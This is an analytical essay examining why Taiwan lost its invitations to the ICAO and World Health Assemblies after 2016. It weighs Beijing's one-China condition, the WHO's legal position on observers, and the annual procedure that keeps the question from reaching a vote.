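On 23 September, four days before the session opened, foreign minister David Lee confirmed that Taiwan had not received an invitation. "While arrangements had been made for their attendance at the last (38th) session", ICAO's communications chief, Anthony Philbin, told Reuters, "there are no such arrangements for this one." ICAO said the preparations differed from those of 2013, when China had asked for Taiwan to be invited, according to The Himalayan Times' *UN agency snubs Taiwan, recognizing Beijing's 'one China'* (2016). VOA reported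 that ICAO officials said they had invited Taiwan in 2013 only because China asked.

Taiwan's exclusion in 2016 is better evidence of who decided than anything from 2013. American diplomats were still required by law to seek a place for Taiwan, and friendly governments had again written to the Council's president on its behalf. Taiwan's air traffic and the safety case for including it were much the same as before, but Beijing's position had changed, and Taiwan was not invited again.

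Beijing also argued more broadly that only sovereign states had the right to take part in UN bodies, a position that China Daily's *Prerequisite for Taiwan to participate in int'l activity is adherence to one-China* (2016) attributes to Lu Kang, a foreign ministry spokesman. Rule 5 contradicts this claim as far as attendance goes, because it provides for observers from organisations that are not states. Lu's other argument, that Taiwan's earlier attendance rested on "temporary arrangements", fits the record better. David Lin had described it in similar terms in 2013.

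Taiwan's officials doubted that accepting the 1992 consensus would have been enough. Chang Tien-chin, a vice-chairman of the Mainland Affairs Council, noted that Ma's government had accepted it and still failed to get into the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that Beijing founded. *Beijing's ICAO reasoning 'an excuse'* (Chiao, 2016) reports his suggestion that Beijing was using the consensus as a pretext. The bank example shows that acceptance did not guarantee entry, but not that Taiwan could have attended the ICAO Assembly without it.

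Some people in Taipei and Washington partly blame ICAO's staff. Members of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) wrote that cooperation with Taiwan had "severely diminished" under Fang Liu, a Chinese national who became ICAO's secretary-general in August 2015. The Taipei Times reported that one of ICAO's monthly publications had relabelled Taiwan's main airport from "Taipei, TW" to "Taipei, CN". The new label is poor evidence for this claim, because it appeared in July 2015, a month before Liu took over. That was also ten months before Ma left office, so ICAO was already treating Taiwan as part of China in its publications while the KMT governed.

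Taiwan still sent officials to Montreal, where they met friendly delegations outside the Assembly to discuss aviation rights, flight safety and counter-terrorism. ICAO also kept Taiwanese journalists out. In 2013 it had at first rejected all their applications, but it reversed that decision after China asked for Taiwan to be invited, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Taiwanese journalists barred from UN aviation agency assembly*.

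### The Assemblies of 2019, 2022 and 2025

ICAO gave a different explanation before the 2019 session, when Philbin cited Resolution 2758 and ICAO's own 1971 resolution to the same effect. Taiwan's foreign ministry called this a deliberate misinterpretation (Hou and Yen 2019). The 1971 resolutions explain why Taiwan is not a member, but they cannot explain why it lost its place as a guest, because they were already in force when Kobeh wrote his letter.

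Taiwan had more public support that year than in 2016. In April, the G7 foreign ministers said that excluding members of the aviation community for political purposes compromised safety and security. Canada, ICAO's host country, also spoke in favour of Taiwan's participation. ICAO still did not invite Taiwan, whose officials had to make their case at a press conference in Montreal the day before the session. Taiwan did not attend the 2022 Assembly either.

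The 2025 campaign was larger still. A week before the session, Republicans and Democrats from the House committee asked the Council's president, Salvatore Sciacchitano, to invite Taiwan promptly, but no invitation came. They argued that Kobeh's letter had set an "established precedent", although Taiwan's own foreign minister had said the opposite at the time.

On the opening day, the American transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told the Assembly that ICAO should include Taiwan in its technical work and that there was "no room for politics on this question". ICAO's *Minutes of the Plenary Meetings* (2026) list China's delegation as the next speaker but do not reproduce either statement. Ten of the twelve states that recognise Taiwan also spoke in its favour. Of the other two, the Holy See does not belong to ICAO and Haiti did not raise the subject, according to the Taipei Times. The Assembly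 had registered 67 observer delegations.

Taiwan's next chance to attend a regular session will come in 2028. China will still be on the Council, one of the two bodies that can invite observers under Rule 5. *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026) lists China among the 40 members who will serve until then.

### What Taiwan controls in the air

The case for including Taiwan rests on its control of the Taipei Flight Information Region (FIR). ICAO's system divides the world's airspace into about 300 FIRs, and in each one a single authority controls traffic and gives pilots the information they need. The Taipei FIR covers 180,000 square nautical miles between Japan and the Philippines. It borders four others, run from Fukuoka, Manila, Hong Kong and Shanghai, so Taiwanese and Chinese controllers have to hand aircraft over to each other.

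The Taipei FIR served about 1.64 million flights in 2024, or some 4,500 a day, according to figures from CAA head Ho Shu-ping published in Taiwan Today. It served about 1.53 million in 2015. Taiwan reported more than 1.75 million for 2018, before the pandemic, but described these as instances of air traffic control service, so the totals may not be strictly comparable.

Much of this traffic never lands in Taiwan. The busiest route in 2025 carried flights from Southeast Asia and Hong Kong to Japan and North America. The three foreign airlines that paid the most to cross the region were Cathay Pacific, Hong Kong Express and Korean Air, the Taipei Times reported. The first two are based in Hong Kong, so airlines from Chinese territory are among the heaviest users of a service whose operator Beijing keeps out of ICAO.

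### Following the rules without a seat

Taiwan follows ICAO's standards although it has no part in writing them. ICAO sells its publications through agents and booksellers, so a non-member can read a finished standard. But Taiwan has a harder time learning early what will change, asking ICAO what a new rule requires, or arguing for a different one. Congress listed these problems in the 2013 law, along with exclusion from technical assistance and seminars. The House committee added in its letter that Taiwan cannot use ICAO's secure information platforms.

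The CAA fills some of the gap by working closely with the US Federal Aviation Administration and posting its own aeronautical data on its website for anyone to use. Airlines provide another route. In June 2026 Sun Chia-ming, president of Taiwan's EVA Air, joined the board of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, according to Taipei Times' *EVA Air president elected 1st Taiwanese board member of IATA* (2026). IATA's *ATConf/7* describes it as an official observer at ICAO, a status the CAA lacks, and as the only airline organisation that may submit papers and technical advice there. However, Sun sits on the board as an airline executive, and IATA represents airlines, not the authorities that control airspace.

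Whether Taiwan also depends on Beijing for information is disputed. China's aviation authority said in 2013 that it had "actively assisted" Taiwan in getting material from ICAO. During that year's Assembly, an ICAO consultant, Denis Chagnon, told reporters that Taiwan's own data should reach ICAO through China. Shen replied that Taiwan had never asked China to forward anything. She admitted that getting safety information from ICAO was difficult, and hoped that Taiwan would receive it directly from ICAO after the Assembly.

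The visit does not seem to have achieved that. Six years later, Winston Wen-yi Chen, Taiwan's representative in Canada, said Taiwan still had no real-time access to complete information and regulatory updates. As a result, it had to spend more time and money meeting ICAO's standards, according to the Taipei Economic and Cultural Office in Canada's *Taiwan Urging Global Community to Support Immediate Inclusion in International Civil Aviation* (2019).

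### Risk or actual harm?

Taiwan and its supporters say that exclusion endangers passengers, but their documents provide stronger evidence of inconvenience than of danger. The 2013 law calls Taiwan's absence "a serious gap in global standards", and the House letter warns of "avoidable aviation incidents", but neither names an accident or near miss caused by that absence. The health campaign, by contrast, could point to the delay in getting WHO help during SARS.

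Taiwan's success as an aviation hub both supports and weakens the case for including it in ICAO. The House letter notes that 90 airlines connected the island with 117 cities in 2024, and that its main airport ranked 13th in the world for international passengers. The letter argues for including Taiwan because a failure there would affect many countries. But the same figures also suggest that Taiwan has managed to keep up with international practice from outside, with some extra difficulty.

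The most concrete danger in the letter is that China has declared temporary danger zones and military exercise areas around Taiwan without consulting it. China has also opened flight routes, including M503 and three that branch off it, close to the median line of the Taiwan Strait, the unofficial boundary between the two sides. The letter calls these actions inconsistent with ICAO's standards. Neighbouring controllers need to agree on such changes before aircraft use the airspace. Attending the Assembly as a guest every three years would do little to help Taiwan with this. Access to ICAO's technical meetings would be more useful, because Taiwan could raise a new route there before it opened.

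## Why did the invitations stop after 2016?

The invitations stopped because Beijing withdrew its consent. Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP became president in May 2016 and declined to endorse the 1992 consensus, which Beijing treated as the condition for Taiwan's attendance. Taiwan still took part in that month's WHA because the WHO had sent the invitation two weeks before Tsai took office. ICAO did not invite Taiwan to its Assembly that September, and the WHO has not invited Taiwan to the WHA since 2016.

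### The last invitation

Tsai won the presidential election on 16 January 2016 and took office on 20 May. Beijing began pressuring Taipei between those dates. In March it resumed diplomatic relations with Gambia, a former sponsor of Taiwan's WHA bids. In April Kenya deported eight Taiwanese accused of telecom fraud to China instead of Taiwan, and a week later Taiwan's representatives had to leave a steel symposium in Brussels. By then member states had received their WHA invitations, but Taiwan had not. Many observers saw all this as a warning to Tsai to accept the 1992 consensus, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan’s WHA Status in Limbo*.

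Margaret Chan signed Taiwan's invitation on 6 May, 17 days before the Assembly opened and three days before registration closed. Even the hurried invitation of 2009 had given 20 days' notice. The full text appears in a Central News Agency report by 戴 (2016), *世界衛生大會邀請函全文*. Chan addressed the health minister, Chiang Been-huang, as "Minister" and used the name "Chinese Taipei", as before. But she opened the letter by citing Resolution 2758 and Resolution WHA25.1, and wrote that she was inviting Taiwan "in line with the One-China principle as reflected therein".

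The Taipei Times reported that no earlier invitation had mentioned the principle. But Chan told reporters in Geneva on 17 May that the WHO had always invited Taiwan on this basis, according to Focus Taiwan. In the leaked 2010 memo, the WHO had told staff to list Taiwan under China, which supports her account. The difference in 2016 was that the WHO put the condition in a letter to Taiwan, just before a party that rejected it took power.

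The outgoing KMT government was divided over how to respond. Ma's office viewed the invitation positively, as an extension of the 1992 consensus, but his foreign ministry called the one-China wording a unilateral statement of the WHO's own position (Tang, Lu and Low, 2016, *WHO’s ‘one China’ statement unilateral*). Johnny Chiang, a KMT legislator and Ma's former information minister, went further by proposing a motion stating that Taiwan's government had never recognised Beijing's one-China principle, because the government took "China" to mean the Republic of China. The legislature also passed a KMT motion that called the invitation an attempt to belittle Taipei (Taipei Times, *Legislators react to WHO ‘belittlement’*).

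On the day Chan signed the letter, Ma Xiaoguang, the spokesman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, called Taiwan's attendance since 2009 a "special arrangement" that rested on both sides' adherence to the 1992 consensus, and described the 2016 invitation as a goodwill gesture, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's participation in WHA based on One China principle* (2016). The Taipei Times reported that he also said the arrangement could hardly continue if the "political basis" were destroyed. He gave this warning two weeks before Tsai took office, so Beijing did not invent the explanation afterwards.

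### What Tsai said about 1992

Before taking office, Tsai's team had to decide whether to attend. On 8 May it announced that the incoming health minister, Lin Tzou-yien, would go. Taiwan's representative in Geneva delivered the registration by hand the next day, with letters from both the outgoing minister and Lin, according to the Liberty Times. As opposition leader, Tsai had criticised Ma for accepting a place at the WHA on these terms.

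In her *Inaugural address*, Tsai partly met Beijing's demand. She acknowledged that the bodies negotiating for Taipei and Beijing had reached "various joint acknowledgements and understandings" in 1992, and said, "I respect this historical fact." She promised to conduct relations under the constitution of the Republic of China and an existing law whose title refers to the "Taiwan Area" and the "Mainland Area" rather than to two countries. But she never used the phrase "1992 consensus" or said that the two sides belonged to one China. She also counted "the democratic principle and prevalent will of the people of Taiwan" among the foundations of the relationship.

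Alan Romberg, an American specialist on cross-Strait relations, thought Tsai Ing-wen had taken further steps to calm fears that she would seek independence. But she had still not embraced any form of "one China" or disowned independence, as Romberg notes in *Tsai Ing-wen Takes Office*. Beijing replied that she had been ambiguous about "the nature of cross-Straits relations" and called her inaugural speech "an incomplete test answer". The reply, reproduced in Brookings' *Tsai’s inauguration in Taiwan*, also sets out the answer Beijing wanted, which was that both sides belong to one China and their relations are not between states.

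Three days after the inauguration, Lin was in Geneva, where he gave the WHO's legal counsel a letter for Chan protesting against the one-China wording (Tzeng, Chiang and Hsu, 2016, *Taiwan delivers protest letter to WHA over 'one China' reference*). Ma's health minister had done the same over the leaked memo in 2011. Lin also shook hands with China's health minister, Li Bin (Associated Press, 2016). In his speech, he thanked Chan for her help and asked members to support "the 23 million citizens of Chinese Taipei" (Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, *Statement of Minister*).

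A DPP government attended the WHA once, under a name and on terms that its leaders disliked. Beijing allowed the visit although it had already judged Tsai's speech inadequate.

### The missing invitation of 2017

On 12 May 2017, ten days before the next Assembly, the WHO official Timothy Armstrong told reporters that Chan was "not in a position" to invite Taiwan. He said talks were continuing, according to KFF's *Negotiations Ongoing, ‘Anything Possible’ For Taiwan’s Prospect Of Attending World Health Assembly*. Asked whether China was preventing the invitation, Armstrong replied that this was not his understanding. *Longest, Biggest World Health Assembly Ever Set To Open With Election* (Saez, 2017) reports that he did not give a reason. Taiwan's foreign ministry, however, protested in *Republic of China (Taiwan) rejects WHO characterization of its participation* that Armstrong had blamed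 "the absence of a cross-strait understanding" at the same press conference.

Eleven states that recognised Taiwan then asked the Assembly to discuss inviting it. The Assembly dropped the item on its opening day, 22 May, without a vote. *Taiwan Lobbies For Invitation To World Health Assembly* (Saez, 2017) reports that China's delegate said Beijing had consented to Taiwan's attendance under a special arrangement, which no longer held because the DPP denied the one-China principle. Hong Kong Free Press quoted the delegate as saying "the political foundation" was "not there anymore".

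The WHO was more open about its reasons a year later. A spokesperson told Intellectual Property Watch that Taiwan's attendance until 2016 had rested on a cross-Strait understanding, and that in 2017 there was none, "so there was no basis for an invitation" (*Blocking Taiwan From Joining WHO Affects Global Health Security, Officials Say*). The spokesperson added that the Secretariat would gladly help Taiwan return if the understanding were restored.

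### Did the WHO's leader or its rules change?

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus cannot have caused the break as the WHO's Director-General, because Chan still held that post when Taiwan received no invitation in 2017. The Assembly elected Tedros on 23 May 2017, the day after it dropped the item on Taiwan, and he took office on 1 July. He has led the WHO for most of the years in which Taiwan has been absent, and some people suspect that he shut Taiwan out because China had supported his election. Dupont (2020) discusses this theory in *Taiwan – The Contested Bone Of Global Health Diplomacy Amid Pandemic Mayhem*.

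The strongest evidence about why the invitations stopped is that Chan invited Taiwan in 2016 but not in 2017, so neither her views nor her background can explain the difference. Her Hong Kong origins have also aroused suspicion, but she had the same origins when she invited Taiwan in 2009. The comparison is less clear for ICAO because it appointed a new secretary-general between inviting Taiwan in 2013 and refusing it in 2016.

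The comparison depends on correct dates, and two otherwise useful accounts each get one wrong. Chan's one-China letter is dated 6 May 2016 and invites Taiwan to the 69th Assembly, which met that month. Talmon dates the letter to May 2017, which would mean that Chan had invited a DPP government a year into its term. Tsai was elected in January 2016, and she referred to "the January 16th elections" when she took office that May. Dupont places her election in January 2017.

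Tedros kept Taiwan out in later years, and his staff gave the same reason Chan's staff had given. In 2019 his spokesman Christian Lindmeier said the WHO had based earlier invitations on a "cross-strait understanding" and did not issue them without one, according to the Taipei Times.

The rules had not changed either. The resolutions of 1971 and 1972 were in force throughout, and Chan cited both in the letter that invited Taiwan. The China Collection's *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly*, which argues for inviting Taiwan again, points out that neither the WHO nor Chinese officials said between 2009 and 2016 that Taiwan's presence violated the resolutions. Talmon takes the opposite view of what the law requires, but also writes that "legally and factually, nothing has changed" since 1997. Whether or not the WHO's legal reasons for refusing are sound, they cannot explain why it refused in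 2017 but not in 2016.

The government in Taipei changed, and Beijing no longer consented to the invitations. Gian Luca Burci, a former chief legal counsel of the WHO, told Dupont that the invitations to Ma's government had been "almost like a reward to Taiwan", based on an understanding that satisfied all the key countries. Taiwan still had foreign supporters after the invitations stopped. The American health secretary, Tom Price, told the 2017 Assembly that Washington was disappointed that Taiwan had not been invited. The health case for including Taiwan was at least as good as it had been in 2009.

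### Thirty years of results

The WHA refused Taiwan under both parties before 2009, so the change of government in 2016 needs to be set against a longer record.

| Period | Party in office | WHA | ICAO Assembly, regular sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | KMT | Refused every year | Absent |
| 2001–2008 | DPP | Refused every year | Absent |
| 2009–2015 | KMT | Attended every year as an observer | Absent in 2010, guest in 2013 |
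| 2016 | KMT until 20 May, then DPP | Invited under the KMT, attended under the DPP | Not invited |
| 2017–2026 | DPP | No invitation in any year | Absent in 2019, 2022 and 2025 |

Of the thirty yearly decisions on inviting Taiwan to the WHA, twelve came while the KMT was in office and eighteen while the DPP was. Taiwan received eight invitations, all under the KMT. The 2008 decision counts as one of the DPP's because the Assembly refused Taiwan the day before Ma's inauguration. Taiwan's early absences from ICAO are weaker evidence about either party, because its government began campaigning for a place there only in 2009.

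The WHA turned Taiwan away four times between 1997 and 2000, while the KMT governed, so a KMT government was clearly not enough to secure an invitation. In July 1999 Lee Teng-hui, then president, described cross-strait relations as "state-to-state", a formula that Tsai had helped to prepare, according to Brookings. Lee's position was much further from Beijing's than Ma's was, which suggests that Beijing cares more about what a Taiwanese government says about China than about which party runs it. But Lee's remark cannot explain the refusals of 1997 and 1998, which came before it.

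Accepting the 1992 consensus was not enough to secure an invitation either. Ma's government had accepted it for two years when ICAO held its 2010 Assembly without Taiwan. Taiwan did not attend an ICAO Assembly until 2013, four years after its first WHA as an observer.

It is harder to show that a DPP government could never obtain an invitation. The eighteen refusals provide limited evidence, because each year's result mostly repeated the one before. The outcome at the WHA changed only twice in three decades, in 2009 and 2017, each time about a year after a new party took office in Taipei, and the 2000 handover did not change it. ICAO adds one more invitation and one more withdrawal, but these are not independent of the WHA's, because the same government in Beijing was behind both.

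Since 2008, every KMT president has accepted the 1992 consensus and no DPP president has, so nobody has seen how Beijing would treat a DPP government that endorsed it or a KMT government that dropped it. In 2005, during the DPP's earlier period in office, Beijing invited Taiwan's opposition leaders to visit while blocking the government at the WHA. The Taipei Times reported that Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council accused Beijing of spreading rumours that it would help Taiwan take part. If Beijing uses access partly to help the party it prefers, endorsing the consensus might not have been enough for a DPP government to keep receiving invitations.

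Because the record is so short, the case for Beijing's role depends heavily on what the people involved said. Beijing, the WHO and Taipei all describe Beijing's attitude as decisive. Their agreement is useful evidence, but each had a reason to say so. Beijing wants other governments to accept its authority over Taiwan, the WHO's staff would rather not take responsibility for the exclusion, and Taiwan's government wants sympathy. Ma Xiaoguang's warning of May 2016 is more persuasive than the later explanations because he gave it before the invitations stopped. ICAO's admission that it had invited Taiwan in 2013 at China's request also supports the case, since it reflects poorly on an organisation that is supposed to make its own decisions. Only Armstrong's statement points the other way, and the WHO's later explanations largely undermine it.

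### Beijing's condition and Taipei's reply

Beijing still gives the explanation it gave in 2017. On 18 May 2026 the Assembly rejected a proposal to invite Taiwan for the tenth year in a row. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the 79th WHA’s Rejection of the Proposal* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says "the political foundation" for Taiwan to take part "no longer exists" because of the DPP's "persistent separatist stance". The ministry added that Taiwan has "no basis, reason or right to participate" without the central government's approval. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Taiwan’s WHAmmy*, Taiwan Affairs Office spokesman Chen Binhua said that month that Taiwan's earlier attendance had been acceptable only because its governments had not violated the one-China principle and the 1992 consensus.

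This account is fair about who ended the arrangement, but "separatist" is a poor description of what Tsai did in 2016. She did not declare independence or abandon the constitution of the Republic of China. Beijing complained at the time that she had not affirmed that Taiwan belonged to one China. The condition was therefore stricter than a ban on moves towards independence, because a Taiwanese government had to make that affirmation and Beijing treated silence as a refusal.

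Tsai's government rejected the condition. The Mainland Affairs Council said in May 2017 that Taiwan's government had never adhered to Beijing's one-China principle, the Taipei Times reported. Johnny Chiang had said the same for the KMT a year earlier. The KMT and Tsai's party differed over the looser 1992 consensus, which had made a deal possible.

Taiwan's officials preferred to argue about health. When a journalist asked whether Tsai's policies had disrupted the arrangement, her second health minister, Chen Shih-chung, said that discussions about the WHA should be based on the right to health and leave politics out. The Presidential Office's *ROC government's position on mainland Chinese interference with Taiwan's participation in WHA* (2017) accuses Beijing of using "a variety of political pretexts" to shut 23 million people out of the international health system. In May 2026 the foreign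 minister, Lin Chia-lung, attributed the tenth absence mainly to "diplomatic pressure from China", according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

The DPP's complaint implies that Beijing is punishing Taiwan's voters for their choice. *China confirms Taiwan barred from World Health Assembly to punish elected leaders*, a Washington Examiner article published during the pandemic, makes a similar charge and quotes a Chinese spokesman who listed the DPP's refusal to accept the 1992 consensus among the reasons for the exclusion. Beijing would answer that it objects to a policy, not an election, and that any government could meet its condition. But Taiwan's voters had just elected a party known to reject the consensus, so Tsai could have kept the seat only by reversing a position she had won on.

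The KMT blamed both sides, calling it "folly" to give in to Beijing's demands and Tsai's refusal to talk to Beijing "just as detrimental" in a tweet quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taiwan and the Future of Its International Participation Efforts* (2021). The second criticism is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2016. Tsai offered "positive dialogue" between the two governing parties in her inaugural address, and her government approached Beijing about ICAO that August. Beijing required a statement about one China before it would agree to anything.

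## Who can invite Taiwan, and is Beijing's consent required?

Either the WHO's Director-General or the World Health Assembly itself can invite Taiwan to the Assembly. Beijing can block both routes in practice, although no WHO rule expressly gives it a veto. This is because the WHO's legal office holds that a Director-General may not invite Taiwan while member states disagree about it, and Taiwan has never come close to a majority in the Assembly. Lawyers still dispute whether Beijing's consent is also legally required.

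### What the rules allow

The Director-General's power to invite observers comes partly from Rule 3 of the Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*. After dealing with the notices that go to members, the rule lists three kinds of outsider whom the Director-General "may invite" to send observers:

- states that have applied for membership
- territories on whose behalf someone has applied for associate membership
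- states that have signed the WHO Constitution but not accepted it

Taiwan was none of these in 2009. The WHO had rejected Taiwan's membership application two years earlier, and nobody had applied on its behalf as a territory. Chan's invitation therefore rested on custom. According to Talmon, Directors-General have generally invited outsiders by analogy with Rule 3, even those the rule does not list. One Director-General justified the custom as "an implied term" that allows invitations if they respect the general purposes of the Constitution.

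The words "may invite" also leave the Director-General free to refuse, so Chen Shui-bian was wrong to argue in 2007 that applying for membership would entitle Taiwan to attend. According to Talmon, East Germany's application gave it no such right either, and West Germany worked behind the scenes to keep it out.

Article 18(h) of the WHO Constitution lets the Assembly invite "any organization, international or national, governmental or non-governmental", whose responsibilities relate to the WHO's. These organisations may send representatives to its meetings, without a vote and on conditions the Assembly sets. But the Assembly may invite national organisations "only with the consent of the Government concerned". Under Article 71, the WHO may also consult and cooperate with international non-governmental bodies as it sees fit, but it needs the government's consent to do so with national bodies,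 governmental or not.

Neither article mentions observers or territories, but the Assembly has invited observers by its own decision, including Palestine and several national liberation movements. It decides most questions by a simple majority of members present and voting, so an invitation to Taiwan would need more votes for than against.

### Can the Director-General act while members disagree?

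In May 2020, the United States and several allies were pressing Tedros to invite Taiwan on his own authority. Washington said he had "every legal power and precedent" to do so. Steven Solomon, the WHO's principal legal officer, disagreed at a press briefing on 11 May. He said member states had supported a "diplomatically agreeable solution" between 2009 and 2016, but their views were now "divergent", so there was "no mandate" for an invitation and the decision belonged to the Assembly.

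Fletcher (2020), in *Swelling Bloc Of WHO Member States Proposes Invitation To Taiwan*, quotes Solomon as saying that the Director-General invites only when "all Member States support doing so". Talmon's account of the briefing does not include the word "all". If Solomon said it, any single government, including China's, can block an invitation. If he did not, the Director-General has to judge whether support is broad enough, and one objection would not necessarily prevent an invitation. Fletcher also reports that Solomon required "consensus", which favours the stricter reading. Applied to every invitee, that reading would let any member end the Order of Malta's invitations by objecting.

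The legal scholar Yu-Jie Chen had already answered a similar statement Solomon made two days earlier. She argued in The China Collection that nothing in the WHO Constitution or the Assembly's rules requires the Director-General to wait for the Assembly, and that Chan never referred her invitations to it.

She is right about the text, since Rule 3 contains no test of members' support. Chan's first invitation also raises a problem for Solomon's account. The Assembly's refusal of May 2008 still stood when Chan sent the invitation eleven months later, after hearing that Beijing and Taipei had reached an agreement. The Secretariat apparently inferred the support of "all Member States" once China had stopped objecting.

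Yu-Jie Chen also argues that the rules and policies were the same before and after 2016, so they cannot explain the refusal. This is a weaker objection to Solomon's position. If the Director-General may invite Taiwan only when members agree, the same rule permits an invitation in 2016 and forbids one in 2017, because China's position changed in between. Her argument is stronger against Solomon's other reason, the resolutions of 1971 and 1972, because they had not stopped Chan from inviting Taiwan.

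There is a reasonable case for Solomon's caution. The power to invite outsiders not on Rule 3's list rests on custom, which gives a Director-General little protection when many members object. Talmon adds that in politically charged cases, namely Palestine and the liberation movements, the Assembly took the decision itself. But these precedents are few, and Chan's invitations to Taiwan count against them. Taiwan was already a politically charged case when she sent the first one, because the Assembly had argued about it for twelve years.

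Solomon's explanation also differed from earlier ones. In 2018 and 2019, WHO spokespeople said that Taiwan could not be invited without a cross-Strait understanding, which came close to admitting that Beijing decides. That position is awkward for the WHO because Article 37 of its Constitution forbids the Director-General to "seek or receive instructions from any government". Waiting for member states to agree is easier to reconcile with Article 37, but it still keeps Taiwan out because China is always among the members that disagree.

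### Does the consent rule cover territories?

Talmon goes further than Solomon, arguing that even the Assembly could not lawfully invite Taiwan against Beijing's wishes. The WHO adheres to the one-China principle, he writes, and Resolution WHA25.1 made the People's Republic the only representative of China. Under Articles 18(h) and 71, the WHO needs a government's consent before it invites a national organisation from that country. Talmon argues that this requirement must apply with even greater force to part of a state's territory. He concludes that an invitation without Beijing's consent would violate China's territorial integrity and interfere in its internal affairs.

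Gian Luca Burci, the WHO's former chief legal counsel, told Dupont that if the Director-General invited Taipei now, it would be like inviting the canton of Schaffhausen to the Assembly without the Swiss federal government's consent.

Both comparisons assume that Taiwan is part of China for the WHO's purposes. If so, the "Government concerned" with Taiwan's health ministry under Article 18(h) is Beijing. Otherwise, it is the government in Taipei, which has been asking for an invitation since 1997. Neither the article nor WHA25.1, which does not mention Taiwan, can settle which is right. Yu-Jie Chen argues that WHA25.1 leaves Taiwan free to take part as long as Taipei does not claim to represent China. Talmon's best support is the WHO's own conduct, since its staff file Taiwan under China and Chan's last invitation cited the one-China principle. But that conduct only shows how the Secretariat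 interprets the resolutions, and its interpretation could be wrong.

Even if Taiwan belongs to China, extending the rule on organisations to territories is doubtful, because the Constitution deals with territories separately. Under Article 8, a territory that does not conduct its own international relations can become an associate member if the government responsible for those relations applies on its behalf. Article 8 would support Talmon's argument better than Article 18(h), since it requires the other government to apply. But it was written for colonies and similar dependencies, and Taiwan conducts its own foreign relations, as its twelve diplomatic allies and its long campaign in Geneva show. The Constitution has rules for states and dependent territories but none for a self-governing island that a member state claims.

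The reason for the consent rule also fits Taiwan poorly. The rule stops the WHO from dealing with bodies under a government's authority without that government's consent. Burci's comparison accurately describes Beijing's claim to Taiwan, but not how Taiwan is governed. Switzerland's federal government can speak for Schaffhausen and answer for what happens there, whereas Beijing does not run Taiwan's hospitals or disease surveillance, so it cannot give the WHO what Taipei can.

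The liberation movements, which Talmon himself lists as precedents, are a more serious problem for his argument. In 1974 the Assembly passed Resolution WHA27.37, which asked the Director-General to invite the movements recognised by the Organization of African Unity or the League of Arab States. Many of these movements were fighting the governments that controlled the territories in question, and the resolution did not require those governments to agree. Talmon could reply that the UN had recognised a right of self-determination for colonial peoples and has recognised none for Taiwan. That difference is real, but it means that the Assembly can invite a group over the objections of the government in control when enough members support the group's cause, so Articles 18(h) and 71 cannot be an absolute bar.

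Talmon also treats Taiwan's attendance from 2009 to 2016 as confirmation that Beijing's consent is legally required, because Beijing consented to it. But the record would be the same if consent were only politically necessary. Only an invitation issued against Beijing's wishes would help distinguish a legal requirement from a political one, and no Director-General has issued one.

He is more persuasive about the health argument. He writes that including Kosovo, Northern Cyprus or Abkhazia would also be good for global health, yet governments do not campaign for their admission on that ground. Kosovo is an odd choice, since about half of the UN's members recognise it as a state. Still, the comparison suggests that Taiwan's supporters care about more than filling gaps in disease surveillance.

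No court has ruled on these questions. Talmon accepts that the Assembly can interpret the WHO Constitution, so a majority that voted to invite Taiwan would in effect be rejecting his interpretation. A member that disagreed could try to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice under Article 75. Until the Assembly holds such a vote or a court rules, Beijing's consent is a legal requirement only for those who already accept that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

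### How the Assembly avoids a vote

The Assembly could settle the matter by voting on an invitation, but from 2017 on it has never reached a vote. Each year Taiwan's allies ask for an extra agenda item on whether to invite it as an observer. The General Committee considers whether to recommend the item. Two countries speak for the proposal and two against, in what Taiwanese reports call a "two-on-two debate", and the item stays off the agenda.

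Diplomats agreed on this format in advance. Burci told Dupont that it was an "elegant solution" used in the three years before 2020: two members of the General Committee would ask for the item, two would oppose it, and the rest would abstain. This let Taiwan's allies put their case on the record, gave Beijing the result it wanted, and spared the other members from choosing between Beijing and Washington in public. The arrangement was in doubt in 2020, when the Assembly met online and postponed the proposal until later in the year. The proposals of 2021 to 2025 also failed.

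The tenth refusal came on 18 May 2026, the opening day of the 79th Assembly. Eleven of Taiwan's allies had submitted the proposal, according to *Taiwan’s WHA Exclusion Shows Urgent Need for Taiwan International Solidarity Act* (2026), a statement by the Taiwanese-American lobby group FAPA. Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA* reports that Palau's vice-president and health minister, Raynold Oilouch, spoke first for Taiwan's side in the debate. He said the exclusion "weakens global disease surveillance" and that the two resolutions "do not authorize another government to represent Taiwan". José Ortellado, Paraguay's vice-minister of health, called Taiwan a "responsible and effective partner".

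China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, replied that Taiwan's participation had to follow the one-China principle, as confirmed by the two resolutions. A Pakistani representative supported him. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *WHO members reject proposal to invite Taiwan to participate in annual assembly* that a Chinese delegate also told members that China did not agree to Taiwan's participation "in any form". Víctor Elías Atallah, the Dominican health minister and president of that year's Assembly, then decided not to include the item.

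Reports differ on who rejected the proposal. Focus Taiwan attributes the decision to Atallah, while Le Poidevin writes that member states rejected the motion and that the Assembly "accepted Taiwan's exclusion". Neither gives a vote count. The accounts are consistent if Atallah announced the outcome and nobody challenged him, which is how the two-on-two format is supposed to end.

The allies ask only for a discussion, so when the Assembly refuses, it does not decide whether it could invite Taiwan or whether Beijing would have to agree. The debate does, however, put the disagreement among members on record. If "divergent views" deprive the Director-General of a mandate to invite Taiwan, the allies' yearly request also helps to show that he lacks one.

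### Why objections count for more than support

The "no mandate" rule makes it much easier to block an invitation than to obtain one. In a vote, Taiwan would need more supporters than opponents. Under the strict version of Solomon's rule, it would need the support of all 194 WHO members (as of 2020). Under the looser version, the Director-General could still decline whenever a visible group of members objected. Neither version requires anyone to show that the objectors are a majority or that their reasons relate to health.

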